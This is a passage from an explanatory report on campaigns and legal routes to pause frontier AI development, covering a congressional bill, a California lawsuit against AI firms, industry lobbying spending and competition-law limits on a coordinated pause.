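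Other campaigners do want to stop frontier development. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. EA Forum's *AI moratorium*, a list of posts on the subject, includes this bill and one for a moratorium on data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March. Neither bill seems likely to become law soon, because Trump opposes slowing down.

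In November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A court order could start a halt without a vote in Congress. But the order would not stop other developers, and a higher court could suspend it on appeal.

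AI companies and their investors have far more money to spend. Peter Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, and thinks their lobbying will get harder to resist as the companies grow and society comes to depend on their products. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives. But Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation, and leaders of several frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that governments can catch up.

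A formal agreement between AI companies to pause could break US competition law, according to an article in Lawfare, because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they supply. One company can pause alone without this legal risk, but that would achieve little. A long pause by the whole industry would therefore probably need a government order, or at least a legal exemption.
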